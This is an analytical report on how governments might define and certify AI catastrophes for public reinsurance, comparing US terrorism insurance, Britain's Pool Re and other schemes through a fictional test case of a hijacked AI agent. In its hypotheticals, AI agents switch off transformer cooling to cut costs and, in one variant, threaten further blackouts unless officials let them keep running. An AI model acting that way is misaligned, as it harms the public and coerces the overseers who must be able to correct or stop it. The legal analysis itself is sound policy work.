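# Defining and certifying an AI catastrophe for public reinsurance

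## What must a government settle before it pays for an AI disaster?

Public reinsurance is a government's promise to pay part of insurers' losses after a disaster too large for private companies to bear alone. Britain has had such a scheme for terrorism since 1993, and the United States has had one since the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA). The United States also has an older arrangement for nuclear accidents, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. As of December 2026, no government runs such a scheme for artificial intelligence. Several writers have proposed one, most recently in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

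The case for public cover is that AI losses may be correlated. Insurers normally limit their risk by covering many customers who are unlikely to suffer losses on the same day. This works less well when those customers all depend on the same few AI models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments, so a single fault or attack could produce claims from thousands of unrelated businesses. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, has warned prospective shareholders that a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity.

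A government that accepts this case still has to write down when it will pay.

### How a loss reaches the state

A business pays an insurer a premium, and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses. The business pays the first part of a loss itself (the deductible), and the insurer pays the rest up to a maximum (the limit). The contract may also leave out whole types of loss (an exclusion). Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, from a reinsurer that takes on part of their claims, often the part above an agreed sum. A public layer, or backstop, covers losses above the reinsurers' share.

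Suppose a freight company has a policy with a deductible of $1 million and a limit of $8 million, and it loses $12 million when its computer systems stop. The insurer pays $8 million and the company bears the other $4 million. If 100 of the insurer's customers suffer the same loss in the same event, the insurer owes $800 million. Its reinsurance contract covers losses between $200 million and $500 million, so the insurer pays the first $200 million and the reinsurers pay the next $300 million. The insurer also pays the last $300 million, unless the event qualifies for a public layer that covers losses above $500 million, in which case the state pays it.

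The 100 companies still bear $400 million between them. Insured loss is what insurers must pay, here $800 million. Economic loss is the total cost to everyone, here at least $1.2 billion. In a real disaster the gap can be much wider. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the attacks of September 11, 2001 at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $42 billion for property and $14 billion for loss of life. They attribute most of the cost to fear and its effect on consumers. Insurers made matters worse by excluding terrorism from commercial policies, which stopped construction projects because lenders required the cover (Insurance Journal, 2026). Congress passed TRIA in response, to keep insurers selling cover rather than to compensate everyone who had lost money.

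Public reinsurance needs a trigger, a condition that must be met before the government pays. A private reinsurer negotiates wording and price with each insurer, whereas a government makes one promise to the whole market by statute and has examined few of the risks it covers. Insurers can rely on that promise when setting premiums only if they know in advance which disasters it covers. In some schemes, the trigger includes certification, an official decision that an event meets the legal definition.

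Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that governments cannot credibly promise to withhold relief after a major disaster, so they are already exposed to the loss even if they have not agreed to bear it. A written trigger defines that exposure by specifying which events the public reinsurance covers. If the trigger is too broad, taxpayers will pay for ordinary software failures, and insurers will have less reason to monitor their customers. If it is too narrow, insurers will set premiums and exclusions as though the public reinsurance did not exist.

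### Four questions with four different answers

Discussions of public cover often run together four questions that have separate rules and separate decision-makers.

| Question | Where the answer lies | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the policy cover the loss? | The insurance contract | The insurer, then a court or arbitrator if the parties disagree |
| Does the event qualify for the public layer? | The statute that creates the layer | Whoever the statute names |
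| How much does the state pay? | A formula in the statute | The scheme's administrator, working from insurers' claims |
| Who is legally liable? | Liability law | A court, sometimes years later |

The first question is whether insurance covers the loss, and for AI that is unsettled. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, add-on clauses and exclusions. They found that insurers publicly offer to cover some threats and exclude others, while many fall under older policies written without AI in mind. Disputes over those older policies are often about whether AI caused the loss, served as a tool, was the product that failed, or was merely in the background.

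The insurer AXA XL has named four AI scenarios, including a payment fraud using a faked voice or face and an outage at a major AI provider. Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that AXA XL says each scenario involves different policies but does not say which. The research organization RAND studied insurers' regulatory filings and inferred that the largest group neither covers nor excludes AI losses explicitly. Hinton (2026) writes in *RAND Read The Filings* that this silence keeps a claim possible and makes a dispute more likely.

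Public reinsurance depends on what insurers pay, so an event could meet every condition in the statute and still cost the government almost nothing if exclusions had already removed AI losses from most policies. CSIS cites press reports that US state regulators approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. However, RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the standard exclusion clauses that became available in January 2026, so nobody yet knows how much cover has been lost. The US terrorism scheme addresses this problem by requiring certain insurers to offer terrorism cover (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). Without a similar requirement, an AI scheme could end up reinsuring very little.

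Conversely, a policy may cover a loss from an event that does not qualify, in which case the insurer and its reinsurers pay without public help. Even a qualifying event does not guarantee a government payment, because the formula may require insurers to absorb a large sum first. The formula may also let the government recover its money later through surcharges on premiums.

Liability is less closely tied to the other three than it may seem. Much commercial insurance is first-party cover, which pays for the policyholder's own losses. A shop that claims for a week of lost sales does not have to prove who broke the payment system. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to others, so it depends on a legal claim against the policyholder. Attribution, which means establishing who or what caused an event and on whose behalf, can matter to both kinds of cover because some policies exclude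 losses caused by certain parties. Whoever drafts the statute must decide whether attribution should also matter to certification.

### What the proposals leave open

Trout's 2024 paper proposes a mandatory "AI Disaster Insurance Program". Any developer that trains a model above a set amount of computing power would pay the government a fee for each training run, and the government would cover the developer's liability for disasters. The fee would be based on risk estimates from a regular survey of experts, with payments designed to reward honest answers. Trout prefers this to reinsurance because it removes the insurer from the middle and charges the company that creates the risk directly. But because the program covers liability, it could not pay until somebody had established that the developer was liable. The computing threshold determines who must join but not which disasters count, and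 Trout's sample survey question refers only to the likelihood of "disaster D" within a given time.

*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) uses the Price-Anderson Act as a model and offers a framework, a pricing method and an oversight plan. The abstract's examples, risk-management tools in health care and autonomous vehicles, suggest a steady flow of individual injuries. For these, the state would need a rule for sorting claims more than a test for a rare catastrophe, and the abstract contains neither the rule nor the test.

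*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, written by people from insurers, AI companies and universities, draws on the same nuclear precedent. It describes three tiers, in which private insurers pay first, the AI industry pays collectively next, and the government covers the excess. The paper calls this discussion preliminary and sets no test for what would qualify. It also leaves the amounts open. CSIS says the paper proposes roughly $500 million for the first AI tier and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, but the paper's figures of $500 million and $13 billion describe nuclear power, and it labels the proportions in its AI diagram as illustrative.

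The Price-Anderson Act caps the nuclear industry's liability, and any payment above the cap would need approval from Congress under special procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). A government that uses the Act as a model for AI must decide whether payments above the cap should also require a vote after the event. Such a vote would spare drafters from defining a catastrophe in advance, but insurers would not know whether the government would cover losses above the cap, and the top layer of coverage was meant to give them that certainty.

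CSIS comes closest to proposing a test for which disasters qualify. It recommends that Congress prepare a layered scheme and introduce it in stages. The statute would define in advance a category of failure in a foundation model (the general-purpose model on which other products run), a threshold for total losses, and an authority to certify. CSIS leaves Congress to choose the category, the threshold and the authority, but expects a decade of lawsuits over what triggers payment if the statute doesn't define them.

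Others would rather build up the private market. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favors requiring a few major developers to insure catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, also proposes a mutual. Trout and Dattani both work at a company that sells AI insurance. Carpenter and colleagues propose a smaller public step, a yearly exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical AI catastrophes. The exercise would produce evidence for setting a threshold without committing the government to pay anything.

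Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that the problem is serious. They predict that AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did in the United States, from almost nothing to a $16.6 billion business. CSIS replies that if they are right, a backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. That assumes the trigger is clearly defined, because a vague one could make the state pay for losses that a healthy private market would have covered.

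### The test case

The following case is fictional. Its facts stay fixed, so that different rules can be tried on the same disaster.

A developer trains a general-purpose AI model. A second company, the deployer, builds an agent on it, which is an AI system that takes instructions in ordinary language, makes a plan and carries it out with little or no supervision. This agent maintains software for many businesses. Criminals, the attackers, hijack the agent and use it to make harmful changes to customers' systems. The attackers lose access at the end of day 3, but the agent keeps making harmful changes until day 9.

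| Period | State of the agents | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 3 | Attackers have access | $3.5 billion |
| Days 4 to 7 | Attackers have lost access; harmful changes continue | $1.5 billion |
| Days 8 and 9 | Harmful changes continue, then end | $1.0 billion |
| Total | | $6.0 billion |

Of the $6 billion insured loss, $0.8 billion is physical damage and $5.2 billion is lost income and the cost of restoring systems. The economic loss is $20 billion, and there are no deaths.

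The case assumes that insurers must pay $6.0 billion under their policies. Businesses and the public bear the remaining $14 billion, which a layer that reinsures insurers would not cover.

Whether the event qualifies is much harder to settle. A statute written for attacks on AI systems might cover the first $3.5 billion but exclude the $2.5 billion that followed, when no criminal had access to the agents. One written for AI malfunction might cover only the later losses. The category that CSIS suggests, failure of a foundation model, could exclude both, because the facts do not establish a defect in the model itself. Size does not clearly settle the question either. Trout and colleagues use "catastrophic" for losses from about the hundreds of millions of dollars upward, and "societal-scale" for losses above $50 billion, which they regard as almost uninsurable in private markets. Losses in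 the test case are well above the first threshold and well below the second.

How much the state pays depends on these choices as well as on the formula, since a threshold could fall between $3.5 billion and $6.0 billion. Deciding who is liable can wait longer, because customers who claim under their own policies need not show whether the developer, the deployer or the attackers were at fault. Their insurers may later sue to recover what they paid. If the state has covered part of those claims by then, the statute also has to settle who keeps the recovered money.

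## How does the United States certify terrorism, and would an AI disaster qualify?

TRIA is the closest American model for a public layer against AI losses. The Treasury reimburses insurers for part of what they pay after an "act of terrorism", and the Secretary of the Treasury decides which events qualify. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026), no Secretary has certified an attack and the Treasury has made no payments under the program. Any answer about AI therefore relies on the wording of the law, Treasury's explanations of it, and the work of government auditors who have compared the definition with cyberattacks.

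### The elements of the definition

The *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* sets several conditions for certification, all of which must hold. One is circular, because it requires the Secretary of the Treasury to find the event "to be an act of terrorism". *The Process for Certifying an "Act of Terrorism"* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2015) sets that phrase aside and analyzes three general criteria, which concern the danger of the act, the place of the damage and the purpose behind the act. In a doubtful case, however, a Secretary who did not regard the event as terrorism in the ordinary sense could rely on the phrase to refuse certification.

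The act must be violent or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure. Treasury reads these as alternatives, so a nonviolent act can qualify if it is dangerous. An attacker who overheats a furnace by changing its software would meet the test. It is less clear whether only erasing a company's records is dangerous to property, because Congress defined neither "dangerous" nor "property".

The act must also have caused damage in the United States, or damage abroad that affects a US air carrier, certain ships with American ties, or the premises of a US diplomatic mission. The location of the attacker does not matter. A related rule limits payment to losses in these categories. An attack that damaged factories in Ohio and Germany could qualify because of the damage in Ohio, but the Treasury would reimburse nothing for the German factory.

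The third criterion requires that one or more individuals committed the act in an effort to coerce the American public or to change US government policy or conduct through coercion. Congress did not define "individual", the word it used here, but it did define "person", a wider term that includes individuals, businesses, nonprofit bodies, trusts, estates and units of government. People who work for an organization still count as individuals, but neither term covers software.

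Other federal definitions of terrorism have a looser purpose test than TRIA. Treasury's sanctions rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Terrorism* (2025), cover a dangerous act that "appears to be intended" to intimidate or coerce a civilian population, or to sway a government by means such as mass destruction. The homeland security definition uses the same phrase, according to a Congressional Research Service compilation. TRIA lacks "appears", so the Secretary must find an actual effort to coerce. It also omits intimidation and requires that the coercion target the American public or the federal government. The same attack could therefore be terrorism under the sanctions rules but not under TRIA.

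Even when an act meets all three criteria, the Secretary may not certify it if it was committed in the course of a war declared by Congress, except for workers' compensation insurance. This bar requires a formal declaration of war, although exclusions in private policies may also apply to undeclared conflicts.

The other limit is the certification floor, which requires property and casualty insurance losses from the act to exceed $5 million in total. Treasury pointed out in 2015 that Congress had not defined "losses". A policyholder might count everything it had claimed, while an insurer might count what it had paid plus its reserves for future payments. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024) now counts any amount subject to payment under an eligible policy, even if the policyholder declined terrorism cover or must bear the cost itself. The total can therefore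 include losses that the program would never reimburse.

Eligible policies include certain commercial lines, such as fire, general liability and workers' compensation, but not commercial motor, medical malpractice, professional liability, health or life insurance. These exclusions would matter for AI. An attack on the software of self-driving delivery vans could produce billions of dollars in commercial motor claims, none of which would count toward the $5 million threshold or qualify for reimbursement.

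### From review to decision

For more than a decade the program had no written procedure for certification. In 2015 Congress ordered Treasury to write one, and Treasury published it in *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program; Certification* (2016). The current rules, sections 50.60 to 50.63 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, set out the following steps.

1. The Secretary starts a review of whether an act meets the definition. No rule fixes how soon after the event this must happen.
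2. Within 30 days of that start, Treasury publishes a notice that the act is under review. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public communication* (2025) requires an update within 30 days of the notice and at least every 60 days after that.
3. The Secretary makes findings on each element, including the declared-war limit and the $5 million floor. At any time during the review, the Secretary may order insurers to report their actual and projected losses.
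4. Within 30 days of those findings, or as soon as is practicable, the Secretary consults the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification* (2025), the act becomes eligible for certification only at the end of this sequence.
5. The Secretary decides. Nobody else may make the decision, no deadline applies to it, and the statute bars courts from reviewing it.
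6. Within five business days, Treasury announces the decision and notifies Congress and the relevant insurance supervisors.

If the Secretary started a review on March 1, the first notice would be due by March 31 and the first update by April 30. Further updates would follow at least every 60 days until the review ended. Treasury need only state in these notices whether the review is continuing, and it may delay them if timely notice is impracticable. The Secretary may also certify an act, or decline to certify it, before publishing any notice.

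The Treasury Secretary must consult two other departments before certifying an act because the purpose test depends on evidence that Treasury does not collect. Treasury explained in 2015 that the nature of an act and the motives behind it may involve law enforcement, intelligence and homeland security, which those departments handle. Neither department can veto a certification. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) required the Secretary of State and the Attorney General to concur, but the Treasury Secretary now only has to consult. Treasury also reads the rules as requiring no consultation when the Secretary decides against certification.

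Insurers and policyholders can send Treasury information, but they cannot force it to open a review. Two groups that commented on the draft rules asked for that right. Treasury refused, saying that Congress had entrusted the judgment to the Secretary alone. It also said that its routine monitoring of events does not amount to a review and requires no public notice. An insurer may therefore hear nothing for months about an event that Treasury is monitoring.

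Treasury's examples of difficult cases show that the cause of a disaster and the size of its insured losses are likely to take longest to establish. If an aircraft crashes into the ocean, investigators may need its flight recorder to tell an attack from a mechanical failure, and recovering it could take years. If someone puts a carcinogen in a city's water, it may take years to tell whether insurance losses exceed $5 million. In an AI disaster, logs of what the agents did and on whose instructions would serve the same purpose as the flight recorder. Treasury's data rules give the Secretary no specific power to demand these logs from an AI developer. The Secretary can order insurers to provide data, and can ask bodies such as state regulators, brokers and catastrophe modelers for loss estimates and the names of affected insurers. Evidence of what the AI did would probably have to come through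 criminal investigators.

The data rules also reflect the kind of attack that Congress had in mind. The Secretary may request, for example, an insurer's exposure in the geographic area of the act. That information is useful after a bombing, but the victims of a compromised AI agent may have nothing in common except their supplier. The rules also allow requests for any other appropriate information, so the Secretary could ask which policyholders used that supplier, although insurers may not have those records.

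### What certification sets off

Certification makes federal payment possible but does not guarantee it. The Treasury pays only if the year's insured losses from certified acts exceed $200 million, and it covers only part of what each insurer pays above its deductible. Within 15 days of certifying an act, the Secretary must tell Congress whether the year's losses are likely to exceed $100 billion, the program's ceiling.

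The decision can also change what private policies cover. Insurers must offer terrorism cover, but customers may decline it, and many policies sold to those who do exclude losses from a *certified* act of terrorism. Treasury acknowledged in 2015 that certification could reduce the cover of a business that had declined the offer. The effect could be large for cyber policies. The Government Accountability Office's *Cyber Insurance* (2022) cites Treasury data showing that 56 percent of policyholders with eligible cyber policies bought terrorism cover in 2020. Certifying an AI attack might help insurers with the claims of that 56 percent while leaving many of the other 44 percent unable to claim.

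The Secretary's certification also makes a federal cause of action the only way to sue for property damage, personal injury or death arising from the act, replacing state-law claims for the same harm. A judicial panel assigns all such claims to one federal district court, or to several if necessary. The court still takes its rules of liability from the law of the state where the act occurred, unless they conflict with federal law. Congress made an exception for anyone who knowingly takes part in the act or helps to commit it, so they can still be sued under state law.

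Certification triggers all of this, whether or not the Treasury pays. An act that caused $6 million of insured losses could bring every injury claim into federal court even though the Treasury would pay nothing. The statute gives the panel 90 days from the act to choose a court, while Treasury's regulation counts the 90 days from certification. A long investigation could easily outlast the statutory period.

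After an AI attack, victims would probably sue the developer and the deployer, since they can rarely recover much from the attackers. A factory owner whose machinery burned would have to sue in the designated federal court. A shop that lost only sales when an AI agent disabled its website might still be able to sue under state law, because the federal action does not cover purely financial loss. The boundary is uncertain, since Treasury's rules on settlements treat loss of use as a form of property damage. Some customers of an AI company could therefore end up in federal court and others in state courts across the country over the same disaster.

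Insurers also lose some control over settlements. If a liability settlement pays one claimant $2 million or more for injury or death, or $10 million or more for property damage, the insurer must get Treasury's approval in advance to count it toward reimbursement. Punitive damages do not count as insured losses. The United States has its own right to recover what it has paid from those responsible, and insurers may not waive or damage that right. Any money an insurer recovers from them reduces the losses on which Treasury calculates its share.

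### Cyberattacks under the definition

Cyberattacks are the closest analogue to an AI disaster that officials have considered under TRIA. Treasury stated in 2016 that the program includes certain stand-alone cyber policies, and it adopted this position in a regulation in 2021. Such a policy is included unless the insurer reports it to state regulators as an excluded type, such as professional liability. An AI supplier's insurance against its own professional mistakes could therefore fall outside the program. Treasury's decision addressed only which policies are eligible and did not make a cyberattack easier to certify. The Congressional Research Service says the statute generally does not address cyberterrorism.

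GAO identified three obstacles to certification in 2022. One is that many cyberattacks may be neither violent nor dangerous. Stealing data, or flooding a website with traffic until it stops working, can be very expensive without threatening life, property or infrastructure. As counterexamples, GAO cited a 2014 attack on a German steel mill that caused massive damage to a blast furnace, and a 2021 attempt to poison the water supply of Oldsmar, Florida. This obstacle therefore applies to some cyberattacks more than others, and Treasury's view that a nonviolent act can still be dangerous makes it smaller.

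The coercion test is harder to meet. GAO observed that many attackers, including those who use ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), seem to want only money. Other attackers coerce targets the test does not cover. GAO cites North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures as coercion of a body outside government. The attack, combined with threats of violence, led to a restricted release of the film *The Interview*. Treasury officials told GAO that in some cases there may also be too little evidence to establish a purpose. The Secretary could infer a purpose from the circumstances more easily if the test depended on how the act appeared.

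The last obstacle GAO identifies is location. Industry representatives suggested that an attack on an American company's overseas server would probably not qualify for certification, even if the company suffered the loss in the United States. Businesses often do not know where a cloud provider keeps their data, so whether a loss qualifies could depend on a storage decision that neither the policyholder nor its insurer made.

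Together, these conditions exclude most of the cyber losses that worry insurers. GAO describes two attacks from 2021. In one, criminals compromised the tools of Kaseya, which supplies software for managing computer systems, and used them to attack about 1,500 organizations with ransomware. The other, on Colonial Pipeline, briefly caused fuel shortages across the southeastern United States and ended in a $4.4 million ransom. Neither attack was known to be an attempt to coerce the public or the federal government. Accidental failures, such as faulty updates, fit the definition even less because they have no attacker. GAO concluded that an attack could cause catastrophic losses and endanger national security without triggering federal support.

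The statute requires both a coercive purpose and an act that is violent or dangerous, although GAO's summary page loosely describes the requirement as an attack that is "violent or coercive". A destructive attack carried out only for profit therefore does not qualify, nor does a harmless one accompanied by a political demand.

In 2022, GAO recommended that Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security jointly assess whether catastrophic cyber risk calls for a separate federal response. Treasury asked for public comments that September in a Federal Register notice, *Potential Federal Insurance Response to Catastrophic Cyber Incidents* (2022), and said in March 2024 that it would explore what form a response should take. Naamane (2025), in *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*, told Congress on GAO's behalf that the recommendations were still open and that Treasury had given no completion date.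 Congress may not settle the matter soon either. Neither of the 2026 renewal bills would change the coercion test, and Recamara (2026), in *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren still regards cyber risk as unresolved.

### Four AI disasters

Suppose AI agents damage power equipment in several states, start fires, and cause $2 billion of losses under eligible insurance policies. Congress has declared no war. The event is dangerous, the damage is in the United States, and the losses are far above $5 million. The remaining question is who was behind the agents, and the table lists four possible answers.

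| Element | No human purpose | Terrorists | Criminal group | State-backed attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent or dangerous act | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Damage in a listed place | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| An individual committed it | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Effort to coerce the US public or government | Fail | Pass | Usually fail | Depends on the aim |
| Outside a declared war | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
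| Losses above $5 million | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Could the Secretary certify it? | No | Yes | Usually no | Sometimes |

The first case is a disaster that no human intended. A utility tells its AI agents to cut costs, and they do so by switching off equipment that keeps transformers cool. The managers who deployed the agents are individuals and may have been careless, but they were not trying to coerce anyone. Their carelessness might make the utility liable without making the event terrorism.

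The requirement that an "individual" commit the act could disqualify an AI disaster by itself. Suppose, in the same disaster, the agents threatened further blackouts unless federal officials let them keep running, and no human had told them to. This looks like an effort to affect the government's conduct by coercion, but it would still fail on an ordinary reading of the statute because no individual committed it. A Secretary might read the word generously, since no court could overturn the decision, but insurers could hardly set premiums on the expectation that a future Secretary would treat software as an individual.

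Terrorists who use AI present the easiest case. If a group directs the agents to damage the equipment and promises more attacks until Washington changes its foreign policy, the event meets every requirement. The definition does not depend on the weapon. It should not matter that the agents chose the substations themselves, since people set them to work for a coercive purpose. An attack with the same purpose might not qualify if the group used AI only to steal and publish medical records, because the Secretary might not find the theft dangerous to life, property or infrastructure.

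A criminal group could cause the same $2 billion of damage as the terrorists but demand money from the power companies. The attack would normally not qualify for certification, because private companies are neither the civilian population nor the federal government. The insurers would then receive nothing from the Treasury.

An attack carried out for money could still be certified, however, because the statute does not require a political or religious motive. If the group demanded $500 million from the federal government to stop the blackouts, it would be trying to affect the government's conduct by coercion, which would seem to fit the definition. The Secretary could nevertheless consider this extortion and decline to find "an act of terrorism". A demand on a city would be more doubtful, because the definition refers to the US government, and the Secretary would have to find an effort to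 coerce the public instead.

State backing does not by itself prevent certification. The officers who carry out an attack are individuals, whoever employs them, and until 2007 the program covered only foreign acts of terrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service. The attack's aim matters, however. A foreign government that disabled the equipment to make Washington lift sanctions would be coercing the U.S. government, but one that did so to test a weapon or to weaken the country before a conflict might not be. States often conceal such operations and make no demands, so investigators might identify who was responsible but be unable to show an effort to coerce.

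An attack aimed at another country may not qualify under TRIA, even if it causes losses in the United States. GAO reports that in the 2017 NotPetya attack, Russian military intelligence planted malicious software through a Ukrainian company's tax program, and that the software then spread by itself around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage. GAO did not assess whether the attack met TRIA's criteria, but if the attackers meant only to harm Ukraine, they were not trying to coerce the United States. AI agents that spread beyond their intended targets would raise the same problem. If Congress declared war in response to a state's attacks, later attacks in that war could qualify only for workers' compensation losses.

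### Applying the definition to the test case

The test case has $0.8 billion of physical damage, so the harmful changes were dangerous to property. Assuming that at least some of the damage was in the United States and that the insured losses arose under eligible policies, those losses of $6.0 billion are 1,200 times the certification floor.

The criminals who caused the first $3.5 billion of losses, on days 1 to 3, meet the requirement that individuals commit the act. But nothing in the facts suggests that they were trying to coerce the public or the federal government, so the first three days do not meet the purpose requirement. The closest precedent is the Kaseya attack, where criminals also reached many businesses through one software supplier.

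The remaining $2.5 billion in losses arose on days 4 to 9, after the attackers had lost access. If the Secretary treats these losses as a result of the original hijacking, they are ineligible for the same reason as the earlier losses. If the Secretary treats the agents' actions on those days as a separate event, the losses are ineligible because no individual committed it. The Secretary therefore cannot certify any part of the disaster. Insurers and their private reinsurers bear the whole $6.0 billion, and lawsuits against the developer and the deployer proceed under ordinary law. Exclusions for certified terrorism do not apply.

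A government that wanted to cover such a disaster might start by deleting the coercion test. That would bring in the $3.5 billion from the first three days. Whether the rest was covered would depend on the meaning of "resulting from", the phrase that connects a loss to an act in TRIA, which Congress did not explain. If the government also dropped the requirement that an individual commit the act, it could cover all $6.0 billion without settling what the phrase means. But the remaining tests would be a dangerous event, damage in the United States, no declared war and losses above $5 million, and a large warehouse fire caused by bad wiring could meet all of them. The terrorist's purpose separates TRIA's catastrophes from ordinary insured losses, so an AI scheme that removed it would need another way to tell them apart.

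## How do other public schemes decide that an event qualifies?

Other public schemes use different tests to separate catastrophes from ordinary losses. Britain considers the organization behind an attack. In Australia, a minister decides which terrorist attacks qualify, and the weather bureau decides which cyclones do. France considers how unusual a flood or drought was. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses written limits for radiation and damage, which it applied to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Unlike TRIA, all of these schemes have been used to make decisions about real events.

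### Britain's certificate and tribunal

Britain set up Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombings had made it impossible for businesses in major cities to insure their buildings. It is a mutual with more than 100 member insurers and an unlimited guarantee from the Treasury. Pool Re (2026) reports that £13.1 billion is available for claims before it would need new government funding, including £2.37 billion in premiums already paid to the Treasury. The Treasury decides which attacks qualify, and it has little financial reason to refuse a small one because these funds would cover the claims.

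The UK's *Reinsurance (Acts of Terrorism) Act 1993* defines terrorism as acts by people acting on behalf of, or in connection with, an organization that tries to overthrow or influence any government in the world by force or violence.

No court has ruled on this definition. A senior Treasury official set out the Treasury's reading in *Letter from HM Treasury to Pool Reinsurance Limited* (Nurse, 2025). Under that reading, an organization can be loose and decentralized, but it needs significant continuity, so people who join in a spontaneous attack are unlikely to form one. The attacker need not be a member, but a lone sympathizer's attack would probably not qualify unless the sympathizer had some connection to the organization beyond shared aims.

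The British test therefore depends on what the organization does, whereas TRIA's depends on the purpose of the particular act. Suppose a militant group that bombs government buildings also raises money by locking companies' files for ransom. The ransom attack would normally fail TRIA's coercion test, but it could meet the British definition because, according to Nurse, an organization with many activities still counts if some of them are directed at influencing a government by force.

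HM Treasury's *2025 Retrocession Agreement* (2025), the contract behind the guarantee, sets out the procedure. If Pool Re or one of its members believes that an attack was terrorism, Pool Re must notify the Treasury, which has 21 days to issue a certificate. If the Treasury doesn't issue one in that time, Pool Re can take the question to a three-person tribunal. Pool Re and the Treasury each appoint a security-cleared barrister from the Attorney General's panel, and the president of the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators appoints a retired senior judge as chair.

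The tribunal decides for itself whether the event was terrorism, and its decision is final. It can hear secret evidence from one side without the other present, but the other side receives a summary. To save time, the two sides do not exchange formal written pleadings. If Pool Re notified the Treasury on March 1, the certificate would be due by March 22. The tribunal could be in place by April 5, and the two sides would have to exchange their evidence by April 12. The hearing and the decision have no fixed dates, but both must come as soon as practicable.

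Policyholders have no right to start this process, and an individual insurer cannot take the Treasury to the tribunal. The 21 days run from Pool Re's notice, not the attack. vLex's *Terrorism Cover For Property Damage And BI Claims* describes a case in which insurers delayed payments while they waited for the certificate.

Once an attack is certified, Pool Re has 28 days to tell its members whether it was conventional or used nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber means, because insurers bear a separate share of the losses for each category. A member that disagrees can ask a senior insurance barrister for a binding ruling. The Treasury and the tribunal therefore handle certification, which may need intelligence material, while insurance specialists handle the classification.

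Pool Re has paid £634 million for 13 certified events since 1993 and has never called on the government guarantee. The count probably omits the latest certificate, since Pool Re's *Annual Report 2023–2024* (2024) already gave both figures. The Treasury issued that certificate for an arson attack at the Machzike Hadath synagogue in north London on March 23, 2026, which damaged the synagogue and destroyed or damaged ambulances. Insurance Business' *Jewish London ambulance attack triggers counter-terror probe* reported that police were treating the fire as an antisemitic hate crime. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Three charged over Golders Green arson attack*, prosecutors charged three people with arson under the Criminal Damage Act. A certificate therefore does not depend on a terrorism charge.

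Certification also determines which insurance responds. Pool Re (2024) explains that if the Treasury certifies an attack, the terrorism exclusion in the property policy applies and Pool Re reinsures the separate terrorism cover. Without a certificate, the exclusion does not apply and the property policy pays. This works well for a business with both kinds of cover, but Pool Re's chief underwriting officer estimates that about 95 percent of small and medium-sized businesses have no terrorism insurance. For them, a certificate could remove the only cover they had.

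### Cyberattacks in the British rules

Pool Re covers some physical damage from cyberattacks. Its agreement excludes losses from hacking, malicious software, phishing or excess traffic that disables a system, but makes an exception for certain consequences, such as fire, explosion, flood, or damage to buildings and machinery other than computers. The insurer has to prove that the exception applies.

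Suppose a terrorist group hacks the controls of a British factory and makes a boiler explode. Repairs cost £10 million, the factory loses £4 million of profit while it is closed, and it spends £3 million restoring erased data. Pool Re could reinsure the repairs and lost profit, but not the data restoration. It would also not cover losses at a neighboring factory whose computers stopped working without any physical damage. If the group was acting for a foreign government, Pool Re would cover none of these losses.

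This wording already mentions AI. The definition of malicious software includes code that an AI system generates or operates, and the definition of phishing includes deceiving an AI system. Both definitions belong to the exclusion, so the references to AI widen it. The agreement does not define "AI system", which could matter if an insurer and Pool Re disagreed about whether a system was AI or ordinary automation.

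A UK Treasury certificate establishes only that an attack was terrorism. Pool Re could still refuse a claim from a certified cyberattack because the loss was not physical, and that dispute would go to ordinary arbitration. Limiting cover to physical damage can leave most of an attack's losses uncovered. *Terrorism Insurance* (Alvarez and Rudman, 2026) describes a US Treasury scenario in which a combined physical and cyber attack on data centers in Virginia causes $14.6 billion of insured losses, 88 percent of them cyber losses.

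BENS's *Public-Private Partnership Approach to a Federal Cyber-Insurance Backstop*, a proposal from an American association of business executives, would copy Pool Re's funding structure for cyber risk but have officials declare covered events, as under TRIA. Officials would need to establish that a large enough attack had occurred, without disclosing its source. This would be a bigger change than the proposal suggests, because it would drop TRIA's coercion test. Alvarez and Rudman put more weight on attribution and want any cyber backstop to set out procedures for it.

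### Australia's declarations

In Australia, the Treasurer decides whether an attack is a "declared terrorist incident" under the Terrorism and Cyclone Insurance Act 2003. The definition follows criminal law and has no minimum loss. The attacker must intend both to advance a political, religious or ideological cause and to coerce a government or intimidate the public.

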